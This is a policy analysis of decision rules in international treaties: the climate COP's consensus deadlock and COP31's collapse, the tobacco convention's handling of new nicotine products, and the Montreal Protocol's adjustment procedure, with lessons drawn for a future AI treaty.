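The climate convention requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. Draft rule 42 would have allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if all efforts at consensus failed. Sarfraz (2026), in *How consensus became a veto on climate action*, recounts that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of the oil exporters' group OPEC opposed the draft rule around the first COP in 1995. Rival proposals on financial decisions also ended in deadlock.

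The parties therefore never adopted the rules. At each session, including COP30 in 2025, they apply all the draft rules except rule 42, according to the UNFCCC record. The Paris Agreement uses the same rules of procedure, so its parties have no voting rule for substantive decisions either.

Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the history of the talks, calls the episode an "act of sabotage". By her account, American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations. As a result, any state that benefits from the consensus rule can block attempts to replace it.

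### When the chair overrules an objector

Presiding officers have twice declared consensus over a formal objection. At Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia alone opposed a package that included the Green Climate Fund, arguing that the package's emission pledges were far too weak. The conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one delegation a veto, and declared the package adopted. Bolivia protested and threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but it stayed in the treaty and the decisions stood.

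Two years later in Doha, Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine, objected to limits on the use of spare emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol. The Qatari president of the conference, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, declared the package adopted while Russia's delegate was trying to speak. The three countries retaliated in Bonn the following June by refusing to accept the agenda of one of the treaty's subsidiary bodies unless it included a discussion of how the COP takes decisions. The body lost its entire two-week session.

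A chair can therefore overrule an isolated objector, but doing so has drawbacks. Russia had already refused a new Kyoto target, so the others could carry on without it. No chair has tried to overrule a large bloc that includes several major emitters, and a chair who did would probably face the tactic used in Bonn from dozens of countries at once.

### The proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico

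In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed a way around the deadlock over rule 42. Article 15 of the convention lets the parties adopt an amendment by a three-fourths vote if consensus fails. The two countries proposed using it to amend Articles 7 and 18 so that the COP could also take most of its other decisions by a three-fourths vote as a last resort.

This approach is legally clever but politically difficult. The parties have never used Article 15 to outvote objectors, and three-fourths of them would still have to ratify the amendment. The amendment would not bind Saudi Arabia if it did not ratify, and the COP would have to work out whether it could adopt a decision by vote for some parties but not others.

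Fifteen years later, the proposal is still pending. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that COP31 held it "in abeyance" on its opening day, 9 November 2026, which means that the parties kept it for later without discussing it. Goodfellow is a blogger who campaigns for voting, but he quotes the independent Earth Negotiations Bulletin at length on the consultation that followed three days later. Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, asked for a working group on the voting options. The Arab Group opposed this and said that consensus was the only way forward. The Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Mexico and Switzerland, wanted to adopt the draft rules with the voting rule included, and to set an expiry date for items held in abeyance.

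A more modest proposal would make the present arrangement permanent. At COP30, the Brazilian presidency suggested that the draft rules, still without rule 42, should apply automatically unless the COP decided otherwise, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The Arab Group was open to this, and a year later in Antalya the EU was ready to accept the presidency's proposal if parties could reopen the matter at any time. The COP would no longer need to go through the formality of applying the draft rules each year, but parties would also lose an annual reminder that rule 42 is unsettled.

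### How COP31 lost its main decision

Turkey and Australia divided the COP31 presidency, with Turkey chairing the conference and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, leading the negotiations and drafting. Their first draft of a cover decision, later called the Antalya Pact, ran to 144 paragraphs. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) described it as a "grab-bag" of competing priorities, and the presidency said in a note that the text was "not intended to reflect consensus".

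The main fight was over fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, the parties had called for a transition away from them, and the EU, Panama and many small island states wanted the new text to repeat the phrase. Some also wanted it to mention a voluntary transition roadmap that Brazil had started. Saudi Arabia led the resistance. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes Bowen's later summary of the Saudi position: "these words must be out".

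A version of the final draft that the UNFCCC dated 2 a.m. on 22 November recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety" but did not name fossil fuels. According to Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the final text also set goals of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% and expanding carbon capture to billions of tonnes, both by 2035. Critics saw the carbon capture goal as a licence to keep burning oil and gas.

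*The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) recounts that the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize refused the text in the closing plenary, though they did not all want the same thing. The Marshall Islands also objected to the carbon capture language, so restoring the words "fossil fuels" might not have been enough. Panama had warned in a letter that it would object to any decision that failed to reform the voting rules. *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that Bowen conceded he could not overcome "unbridgeable red lines". The conference closed about two days late and was the longest climate COP on record.

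Accounts differ on who was to blame. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, told Reuters that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference. MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, adds that negotiators from several regions complained that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while other delegations' meetings were cancelled. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment.

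Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries' positions, blames the EU instead. According to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named the transition, and used a "threatening tone" with at least one developing country. Several developing-country groups said they had not been consulted since 19 November and suspected that the presidency was talking only to rich countries. In the closing plenary, many developing countries said they would have adopted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance and trade.

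Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed negotiators, and both may be right about the other side's tactics. They agree that oil producers kept the phrase out of the draft by threatening to withhold consensus, and that the EU and its allies then stopped the draft by withholding consensus themselves.

### What passed, and what moved to 2027

The parties adopted other decisions despite the loss of the pact. Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, lists decisions on measuring progress in adaptation, helping the poorest countries carry out their adaptation plans, climate finance, technology, and arrangements for the Adaptation Fund to serve only the Paris Agreement. The parties also extended a work programme on a "just transition" for workers by three years. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, reports that they deferred the related just transition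 mechanism to COP32, but Stiell says they agreed to start it in phases. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) also lists steps towards starting the mechanism among the decisions adopted.

The parties failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions, guidance on what national climate plans should contain, and the item on decision-making. All three fell under draft rule 16, which automatically puts unfinished items on the next session's agenda, so the item on decision-making will return at COP32 in Ethiopia in November 2027. Goodfellow notes that the first draft of the pact had proposed a separate route to reform, with high-level consultations and a dialogue in June 2027. That route required the parties to adopt a cover decision.

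Parties can still reach agreement on an item after postponing it. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that negotiators in Bonn used rule 16 to postpone talks on the global adaptation goal in June 2026. COP31 adopted a decision on the goal five months later. But two of the three items postponed in Antalya were the ones closest to what governments must do about emissions.

### Would a vote have produced a stronger text?

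That depends on how many countries backed the proposal to name the transition and remove the carbon capture language, which is disputed. Reuters, as quoted by Goodfellow, reported around 130. European Parliament Research says more than 130 parties refused the final text, which is a different claim, since a country can support an amendment and still accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung say the figure of 130 "fell flat". They list more than 100 countries as non-supporters: the Arab Group, the African Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries (which include China and India), a South American group, and some of the poorest and small island states.

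These counts cannot both be right. The Paris Agreement has 194 remaining parties, but the EU and its member states cannot both vote, so there can be at most 193 votes. The table assumes that every country votes and that, under Third World Network's count, all non-supporters vote against.

| Majority required | Votes needed | If 130 countries support the stronger text | If at most 92 do |
|---|---|---|---|
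| Simple majority, as Panama wants | 97 | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds, as in draft rule 42 | 129 | Passes by one vote | Fails |
| Three-fourths, as Papua New Guinea and Mexico propose | 145 | Fails | Fails |

Even on the more favourable count, the stronger text would have passed only narrowly under draft rule 42 and failed under the proposal pending since 2011. Abstentions would have made it easier to pass, because the draft rules count only parties present and voting. But many delegations had gone home by the Sunday, and the presidency was worried about losing its quorum.

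Voting could also have produced a weaker result. Third World Network reports that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact, though it gives no number. If they and the oil producers made up a majority, they could have adopted the text by simple-majority vote over the objections of the EU and the Marshall Islands. Campaigners for voting tend to assume that their side has a majority. In Antalya, the consensus rule was also the only way a few island states could stop a text they considered dangerous.

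A voting rule might have had its largest effect during the negotiations, before any vote. Depledge argues that under consensus the least ambitious countries limit how strong any decision can be. If Saudi Arabia had known that it could be outvoted, it might have traded the fossil fuel wording for something else, and Bowen could have written a draft for countries with moderate positions. This seems plausible, but under a two-thirds rule any 65 countries could still block a text, and the African Group alone has 54 members.

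Depledge herself gives a reason to doubt that the consensus rule is the whole problem. She says Saudi Arabia probably could not obstruct the talks if China and India completely opposed its position. China and India both fear that new rules would eventually bind them. Saudi Arabia seems able to block the talks largely because bigger countries are content to let it.

### Would the outvoted countries have complied?

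Saudi Arabia could have lost the vote and still pumped the same amount of oil. The Dubai wording only "calls on" parties to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, and each government still writes its own climate plan.

Saudi Arabia's reasons for doing so have become stronger. War has damaged its economy, and a forecast 3.3% fall in national output has increased its reliance on oil, according to CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026). The EU's interests are also mixed. Its climate commissioner walked out as the Saudi delegation began to speak, although the EU had bought $15.6 billion of Saudi crude in 2025 (Das, *It's a shame*, 2026). A different voting rule would not change these economic interests.

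There are few cases of overruled states, but they are consistent with this. Bolivia was overruled at Cancún and kept its own policies. Belarus and Ukraine did not ratify the targets that the Doha amendment set for them. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when its binding target became expensive. A vote can add text to a decision over a major emitter's objection, but no vote or override in the climate record has made a major emitter cut its emissions.

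Conference decisions have some value even when parties don't comply with them. The International Court of Justice used past decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement, and investors and domestic courts may read them too. But the Court gives weight to decisions that express the parties' agreement. A text that passed by 130 votes to 63 would be much weaker evidence of agreement than one that nobody opposed, so voting might produce decisions with stronger wording but less legal force.

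### The wider argument over voting

Supporters of voting usually ask for a supermajority of two-thirds or more rather than Panama's simple majority. EconoTimes' *Al Gore Seeks a New Voting Threshold for COP31 Climate Decisions* (2026) reported that Al Gore, the former US vice president, said at COP31 that it was "literally insane" that one government could stop collective action. Vanuatu's climate minister argued that a small group uses consensus to avoid the duty to cooperate that the International Court of Justice has recognised.

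Aviation may be the best evidence that the consensus rule causes the stalls. Depledge says Saudi Arabia kept the subject largely out of the climate talks for two decades, until the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose assembly can decide by majority, made some progress on it. Without the consensus rule, it is hard to explain how one country could delay an issue for so long.

The case for consensus is stronger than its association with oil producers suggests. Sarfraz reports that the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries argue that voting would let some governments impose decisions on others, and that parties are less likely to carry out a decision adopted over their objection. Developing countries also fear that voting could end the treaty's distinction between rich and poor countries or add new conditions to climate finance. They could outvote rich countries voting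 alone, but rich countries could use money to win over some of the poorer ones. The complaint about the EU's conduct in Antalya shows that developing countries suspect this.

### The reforms of 3 December 2026

Eleven days after the collapse, Stiell announced five changes to the way the climate secretariat works:

1. Successive COPs will follow a multi-year strategy, with closer work between past, present and future presidencies.
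2. The secretariat will advise presidencies more directly on their priorities and negotiating strategies, and propose possible compromises.
3. Its diplomacy with governments will continue throughout the year, so that it can identify obstacles before a COP begins.
4. It will do more to help countries carry out what they have already agreed.
5. It will build a better evidence base on what governments, companies and others are doing.

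The second and third reforms could have helped in Antalya, where negotiators waited days for new texts and some groups felt shut out. None of the five changes the consensus rule. They stop short of what some critics had demanded, according to the Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

The secretariat has no power to go further. Stiell offered to support "Party-agreed requests for further evolution of the process", but the parties would have to agree on any such request by consensus. Some reforms that parties have suggested would also make the COP slower. The Environmental Integrity Group's list, for example, includes holding COPs only every two or three years. That may suit a process that has moved from writing rules to carrying them out, but a COP that had to revise an AI threshold would need to meet more often.

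### Outvoting the countries that build frontier AI

The history of rule 42 shows that an AI treaty has to include its voting rule in the text before anyone signs. If drafters leave the rule for the first COP to settle by consensus, the states that expect to lose votes will have no reason to agree to it.

Suppose an AI treaty has 150 parties and a two-thirds rule, and 120 of them vote to cut the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. If the 30 opponents host no frontier developers, the vote works well. Under consensus, any one of the 30 could delay the cut until the next annual session, by which time AI time horizons would have grown about tenfold. The objector would not need a strong interest of its own, because a developer that could not persuade its home government to object might persuade another, much as the lobbyists in Depledge's account worked through Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

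If the opponents include the United States or China, the vote achieves much less. An outvoted oil producer can ignore a request about fossil fuels with almost no consequences, so it has little reason to leave the climate treaty. But a binding compute limit would require a particular company to stop a training run, and the company's government would have to enforce the limit, break the treaty or withdraw. If it withdrew, the other parties could no longer inspect the models that worried them most. Foreseeing this, they would probably settle for whatever threshold that government could accept.

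Drafters could require a double majority, such as two-thirds of all parties plus most of the states that host large amounts of frontier computing power. With only two or three such states, each would nearly have a veto, while about 147 others would lose the veto that consensus gives them. A government without frontier developers might resent this and could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to safe models or a guaranteed vote on how the treaty shares AI's benefits.

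## How the tobacco treaty dealt with products invented after it was written

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is a close precedent for an AI treaty because the tobacco industry changed its products after states agreed on the text. States adopted the convention in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It has 183 parties, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tobacco COP10 to Address New Products and Industry Interference*. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The drafters mainly had cigarettes, chewing tobacco and snuff in mind. Electronic cigarettes and modern heated tobacco reached the mass market later, and the convention's conference of the parties (COP) has been discussing them since 2008.

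### A voting rule that the parties seldom use

The tobacco COP adopted its voting rule at its first session, whereas the climate COP has never agreed on one. The parties still disagreed about the rule when the session opened in Geneva on 6 February 2006, so they took decisions by consensus while they negotiated it. The rule, published in the WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Decisions and ancillary documents* (2007), requires the parties to first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they decide matters of substance by a three-fourths majority of those present and voting, and procedural matters by a simple majority. Budget decisions always need consensus.

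In practice the parties almost always wait for consensus. *After the party*, a trade-press article (Cameron, 2016), notes that the COP can technically vote but that this "is not the norm". The rules allow a vote only as a last resort, after "all efforts" to reach consensus have failed. Delegates can also postpone a decision, because any unfinished item automatically goes onto the next session's agenda. Changing the rules takes consensus too, according to a WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties paper, so one government can stop the others from lowering the majority needed to win a vote.

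The parties can therefore stall even with a good voting rule. Drafters of an AI treaty could add a deadline, for example by requiring the conference president to call a vote if the parties have not agreed on a new compute threshold within 60 days of a proposal.

The tobacco COP also meets less often than the climate COP. Its rules provide for a session every two years, but the pandemic delayed COP9 until November 2021, 37 months after COP8. At the growth rate METR most recently estimated, AI time horizons would increase more than a thousandfold in that time. Any party can request an extraordinary session sooner, and it must open within sixty days once a third of the parties support the request. But the parties have dealt with new products only at regular sessions.

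### Guidelines that need no ratification

The COP updates the convention mainly through guidelines, which advise governments on how to carry out its general duties.

| Guidelines | Work began | Adopted | Time taken | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free places (Article 8) | February 2006 | July 2007 | 17 months | Make indoor workplaces and public places completely smoke-free, without relying on ventilation or smoking rooms |
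| Industry interference (Article 5.3) | July 2007 | November 2008 | 16 months | Meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and do so openly |
| Packaging (Article 11) | July 2007 | November 2008 | 16 months | Require large picture warnings and consider plain packs |
| Contents and disclosure (Articles 9 and 10) | February 2006 | Partial version in November 2010 | 57 months | Restrict ingredients that make tobacco more attractive, and make companies disclose contents |

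Sixteen or seventeen months is fast for a COP, about half the time it took to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, and no parliament had to ratify the guidelines. They also recommend stricter measures than the treaty does. Article 11 requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of a pack's main surfaces and recommends half, while the guidelines recommend more than half. Article 8 requires protection from smoke in indoor public places but doesn't specify whether a separate smoking room is enough, and the guidelines advise that it is not.

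The guidelines are not binding by themselves. The stated purpose of those on industry interference is "to assist Parties in meeting their legal obligations", according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025). UICC, an international cancer organisation, used stronger wording in 2012, writing that parties "are expected to apply" the guidelines when they develop their policies.

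Tribunals have given the treaty's guidelines some weight. In 2016 an investment tribunal used the convention and its guidelines in its reasoning when it rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay, which had required warnings on 80% of each pack. A World Trade Organization panel upheld Australia's plain packaging rules in 2018. It treated the guidelines as useful support for the policy but declined to call them an international standard.

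There is good evidence that they influenced national law, though it is hard to say how much. One stated aim of Australia's 2011 plain packaging act is to give effect to the convention. The WHO counted 9 countries that required large picture warnings in 2007 and 110 in 2025. But Canada had introduced picture warnings in 2001, and some of the later countries would probably have copied it without any treaty.

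### Why the rules on contents stayed partial

Articles 9 and 10 of the convention most resemble a duty to test AI models, because governments have to measure what is in a product and what comes out of it when the manufacturer knows far more than they do. After almost twenty years, the parties still have not finished the guidelines for these articles.

The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Regulation of contents and disclosure of tobacco products* (2025) gives the history of the treaty's guidelines on this subject. A working group of governments began in 2006 and proceeded "step by step". The COP adopted partial guidelines in 2010 and added to them in 2012 and 2016, but guidance on how to regulate addictiveness and toxicity proved much harder. The working group brought no report to COP8 in 2018, and the parties suspended the group. They asked a separate expert group to find out why so few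 countries were applying the treaty's articles on contents and disclosure. COP9 met online and postponed the matter.

At COP10 the parties disagreed about who should do the remaining work. Many wanted a new expert group, because they thought the working group could not finish without scientific evidence that experts could more easily obtain. Others wanted to revive the working group. The parties could not agree, so neither group took up the work. Stawiska (2024), in *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties Adopts New Decision*, reported that COP10 had created a working group, but the Bureau, the COP's elected officers, later recorded that there had been no consensus.

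The Bureau saw no sign of progress before COP11 in Geneva in November 2025, and proposed postponing the choice indefinitely while helping countries use the existing guidelines. Delegates did not formally adopt even that proposal. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that they settled for an informal consultation group under the WHO's guidance. The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Decisions* (2025) lists fourteen decisions from the session, none on Articles 9 and 10.

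Finishing the text might not have changed much. The expert group blamed the low take-up on poor understanding of the articles, a shortage of laboratories and trained staff, lack of money, legal and political obstacles, and industry interference. A more complete guideline on testing does little for a country that cannot test cigarettes. Many parties to an AI treaty would be in the same position, since few governments can evaluate a frontier model themselves.

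### The protocol on illicit trade

The parties have adopted one protocol to the convention, which is meant to stop smuggling by licensing manufacturers and tracking packs through the supply chain. They agreed to negotiate it in July 2007 and adopted it in Seoul in November 2012. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force in September 2018.

The tobacco treaty's protocol on smuggling took 134 months from its mandate until it became binding, with 64 months for negotiation and 70 for ratification. By the same measure, it took longer than the Kyoto Protocol but less time than the Doha Amendment. Smuggling was a much less divisive subject than cutting emissions, because legitimate manufacturers and tax authorities both lose money to it, but the protocol took about as long. By February 2024, Stawiska counted 62 parties to the protocol, about a third of the convention's membership.

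### New products, session by session

*Experiences to protect the population's health* (Blanco Marquizo, 2024) separates the new products into two groups. Heated tobacco products contain tobacco, which a device heats to produce an aerosol. Electronic cigarettes and nicotine pouches are nicotine products without tobacco leaf. The table tracks both groups across the COP's sessions.

| Session | Evidence the parties had | What they did about new products |
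|---|---|---|
| COP3, November 2008 | None specific to them | Asked the WHO how companies should report on products to regulators, including electronic ones |
| COP4, November 2010 | Secretariat report on smokeless tobacco and e-cigarettes | Asked for a report on countries' experience |
| COP5, November 2012 | The report on countries' experience | Asked the WHO for regulatory options and health evidence |
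| COP6, October 2014 | WHO report on e-cigarettes | Invited parties to consider banning or regulating them |
| COP7, November 2016 | A further WHO expert report | Invited parties to apply more detailed measures, and asked the WHO to monitor heated tobacco |
| COP8, October 2018 | Reports on both markets | Recognised heated tobacco products as tobacco products |
| COP9, November 2021 | WHO and Secretariat reports on heated tobacco | Postponed discussion |
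| COP10, February 2024 | Updated reports | Reached no agreement on regulation, but urged parties to keep monitoring |
| COP11, November 2025 | Secretariat paper on nicotine addiction and industry claims | Considered two rival drafts and postponed both |

For the first six years, each session mostly commissioned a report for the next one. COP6 then produced the first real advice on e-cigarettes, but it left governments free to treat them as tobacco products, medicines, consumer goods or something else.

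The parties acted fastest on heated tobacco. COP7 asked the WHO to watch the market, and 23 months later COP8 agreed that the products fell under the convention. Rappler reported that the parties wanted them to face the same restrictions as cigarettes "despite possibly being less deadly". COP8 was interpreting the existing convention, and an AI COP could do the same if a new kind of system plausibly fitted its treaty's definitions.

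Progress stopped after that. Stawiska reports that at COP10, Guatemala led a group including the Philippines, China, Russia, and Antigua and Barbuda that described the new products as less risky than cigarettes and asked for more research. The Secretariat told TobaccoIntelligence that the session had made no new commitments directly affecting the heated tobacco or e-cigarette businesses. The parties did adopt the Panama Declaration, in which they called industry interference one of the greatest barriers to tobacco control (WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties, 2024).

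### Deadlock in Geneva

COP11 was supposed to take up the question again. Several parties had proposed agenda items on new products, and the Bureau merged them into one whose title referred to the industry's "narrative on 'harm reduction'". That wording made the item hard to accept for any government that thinks switching to e-cigarettes helps smokers. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed it because it treated harm reduction as a matter of industry interference, "not a definitional debate".

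Brazil proposed a draft decision that would have encouraged parties to take further measures against nicotine addiction. A draft position by the Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU lists Maldives, Panama and Thailand as co-sponsors. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which had proposed a working group on harm reduction at COP10, offered a rival text that Sassmannshausen describes as closer to the industry's view. The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Journal No. 6* (2025) shows both drafts still open on the morning of the last day. Andrew Black, acting head of the Secretariat, said afterwards that consensus had not been possible despite "many, many hours of debate". The item moves to COP12 in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027.

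The European Union was poorly placed to help break the deadlock because its members were divided. According to Brussels Signal's *Divided EU will not take part in WHO tobacco control vote* (2025), France, Ireland and Finland wanted ambitious measures, while Germany, Greece, Sweden and several eastern members urged restraint. Europe.Table's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2025) reported on the opening day that the EU would have no say because it had no common position.

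The parties could legally have voted. About 160 attended, so the Brazilian draft would have needed around 120 votes if all of them had taken part. If the EU's 27 members had not taken part, it would have needed about 100, and 34 opponents could have defeated it. No public count shows how many countries were on each side. *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage*, in the harm-reduction magazine Filter, credits "a number of nations" with blocking stricter texts, which suggests more than one or two holdouts.

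Industry pressure clearly played some part. *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, from Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the industry, cites a Honduran government page about a meeting with British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International. The meeting's stated aim was to coordinate Honduras's position for COP11. But the Brazilian draft failed even though it only encouraged governments to act, so the COP would have found a binding limit much harder to agree on.

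Delegates did agree on one measure covering e-cigarettes, a call for a complete ban on using and selling tobacco and new nicotine products on United Nations premises.

### Whether heated tobacco is tobacco, and whether it makes smoke

Article 1 of the convention defines tobacco products as those made "entirely or partly" of leaf tobacco and manufactured for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing. A heated tobacco stick contains leaf, so it meets the first condition. The second is disputed because manufacturers say that inhaling from a stick that never burns is not smoking. COP8 classified the sticks as tobacco products, but left open whether they produce smoke and asked the Secretariat to examine that question.

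Article 8 protects people from "tobacco smoke", so if the aerosol from a heated stick is something else, a company can argue that smoke-free laws do not cover it. Filter's *The WHO’s COP10 Takedown of Tobacco Harm Reduction Takes Shape* quotes the WHO's position that these aerosols are tobacco smoke. The WHO reasons that heat drives chemical reactions in the tobacco, and that an aerosol produced this way is smoke even without a flame. Filter objects that the WHO relied on one reviewer's opinion. Filter's owner receives money from a body that Philip Morris International funds, according to Tobacco Tactics, but the objection has some merit. Whether to call the aerosol smoke is partly a legal choice, even when its chemical contents are known.

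The same dispute spread to customs codes. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Information note on classification of novel and emerging tobacco products* (2023; text dated March 2019) describes a proposed new code for products "intended for inhalation without combustion". The Secretariat objected that this wording might imply that heated tobacco produces no smoke, and noted that companies could use customs codes to lobby against regulation. The World Customs Organization kept the phrase, and the code took effect in January 2022, while the tobacco COP was still waiting to discuss the subject. If a treaty body leaves a definition open for long enough, another organisation may adopt one that the treaty's supporters dislike.

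E-cigarettes are harder to fit into Article 1, because their liquid contains no tobacco leaf. But Article 5.2(b) requires parties to take measures against "nicotine addiction", whatever product causes it. The Secretariat's 2025 paper notes that the COP had never specifically considered that part of the duty, and that the reporting form it revised at COP10 has no question about it. For more than twenty years, therefore, the convention had contained wording that covered e-cigarettes, but the parties had not agreed on what that wording required.

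An AI treaty would face similar arguments. If it covered models trained with at least a certain amount of computation, a developer might claim that a system falls outside it because the system's ability comes from extra computation during use. A broader clause on dangerous capabilities would cover the system, but the parties would still have to decide what the clause required of its developer.

### Harm reduction against precaution

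Supporters of harm reduction point out that burning tobacco causes most of the damage from smoking, so a smoker who cannot quit nicotine will probably inhale far fewer toxic chemicals after switching completely to a product that burns nothing. They argue that restricting the new product as tightly as cigarettes removes a reason to switch. The treaty gives them some support, since Article 1 includes "harm reduction strategies" in its definition of tobacco control. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC*, a briefing from a project with industry-linked funding, argues that market data show consumers already moving from cigarettes to safer products.

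Supporters of precaution worry more about people who have never smoked. Systematic reviews summarised in the WHO's *Progress report on technical matters related to Articles 9 and 10* (2023) found that about 8% of children and adolescents currently used e-cigarettes, with national figures from 1% to 33%. Young non-smokers who used them were more than twice as likely to take up tobacco within 6 to 24 months as those who did not. This association does not prove that e-cigarettes cause smoking, because teenagers who try one risky product may be inclined to try another. Supporters of precaution are also wary because the same companies spent decades concealing the harms of cigarettes.

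The two sides often cite different kinds of evidence on whether e-cigarettes help people quit smoking. Filter cites findings that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine patches and gum. The World Heart Federation told COP11 that the new products have limited effectiveness "outside controlled settings". Both could be right, since people in a trial receive support and instructions that an ordinary buyer does not.

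The harder disagreement is about whose health should count for more. A policy that helps a middle-aged smoker may expose a fourteen-year-old to addiction, and even with better data on each effect, a government would still have to decide how to weigh them. Governments would face a comparable choice over an AI model that helps defenders find software flaws but also makes attacks easier.

### Companies and governments moved first

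The market for newer products grew quickly while the COP deliberated. Philip Morris International, the largest seller of heated tobacco, reported shipping about 7 billion sticks in 2016 (the year of COP7), 41 billion in 2018 (COP8) and 140 billion in 2024 (the next in-person session). The WHO estimated in October 2025 that more than 100 million people vape, including at least 15 million aged 13 to 15. Meanwhile, the share of adults using older tobacco products fell from 33% at the start of the century to 22% in 2023, according to Stawiska.

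METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, now grow by the same factor in about six months as heated tobacco sales did in six years.

Governments set their own rules before there was an international one. Brazil banned e-cigarette sales in 2009, five years before the COP offered any advice on whether to ban them. The European Union adopted limits on nicotine strength and advertising in April 2014, six months before COP6. India banned e-cigarettes in 2019, while the United Kingdom has given them to smokers to help them quit. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) publishes guidance to help each government choose its own approach to heated tobacco.

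National action makes the COP's delay less harmful, because a country can protect its own population from e-cigarettes with its own laws. National action may also make later agreement harder, since governments tend to defend policies they have already adopted. National laws would give less protection from AI, because a ban on selling a dangerous model would not protect a country from a cyberattack launched with that model from abroad.

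### The case that the parties were right to wait

Some of the doubt was real, because lung cancer and heart disease take decades to develop and modern heated tobacco had been on sale for only about four years when COP8 met. Test methods were also incomplete. According to the WHO's 2023 report, laboratories could adapt their cigarette tests for e-cigarettes, but would first have to check how well the equipment traps the aerosol and how much the products vary. A government therefore had a reasonable scientific case for asking for more research before deciding how dangerous these products are relative to cigarettes.

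Scientific doubt explains the outcome at COP11 less well. Governments do not need to know the lifetime risk of vaping to discourage children from starting, and the WHO had already concluded in 2023 that the regulatory options it offered in 2016 remained valid. The parties also did not use the delay to resolve their doubts. They could not agree on a body to finish the work on contents, and they did not take up Saint Kitts and Nevis's proposal to study harm reduction, which many campaigners saw as a way for the industry to gain influence. The parties continued to receive reports but disagreed about who should interpret them.

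The convention also has no default rule for products that scientists still disagree about. Until the COP agrees, each government applies whatever rule it likes, or none. Under the cautious-estimate rule that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for AI, a product would stay restricted while scientists disagreed, and its maker would have to supply the evidence. If the tobacco treaty had included such a rule, the countries and companies that gained from delay at COP10 and COP11 would have had the strongest reason to end it.

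## Treaty procedures that bind states without fresh ratification

The tobacco parties could advise one another about new products, but to create a binding rule they would have had to negotiate a protocol and wait for governments to ratify it. Some other treaties let their parties bind all members much sooner. The best-known example is the adjustment procedure in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

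### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule

The protocol limits how much of each group of listed chemicals a country may produce and consume. Since some chemicals do more damage than others, the parties weight each one by its ozone depletion potential, which compares the damage from a kilogram of it with the damage from a kilogram of CFC-11, once a common refrigerant:

calculated level = Σ (tonnes of chemical × its ozone depletion potential)

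A country's limit is usually a percentage of its baseline, which is its calculated level in an earlier period. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the percentages, dates and baselines, and correct the ozone depletion potentials.

1. A party proposes an adjustment, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before the annual meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote as a last resort.
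3. The United Nations, as the treaty's depositary, notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it, and a party cannot opt out without leaving the protocol.

Under the Montreal Protocol's original text, published by UNEP, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The largest consumers could therefore block an adjustment together. The 1990 London Amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. This is a precedent for a double majority in an AI treaty.

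The parties have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus. The two-thirds rule may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but nobody has tested whether a large country would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take about eight months to become binding after adoption. The parties adopted the first ones on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The parties adopted a later set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The waiting period is six months, but it starts when the depositary sends its notice, which adds about two months. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this delay by starting the period on the day of adoption.

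### The 2007 acceleration

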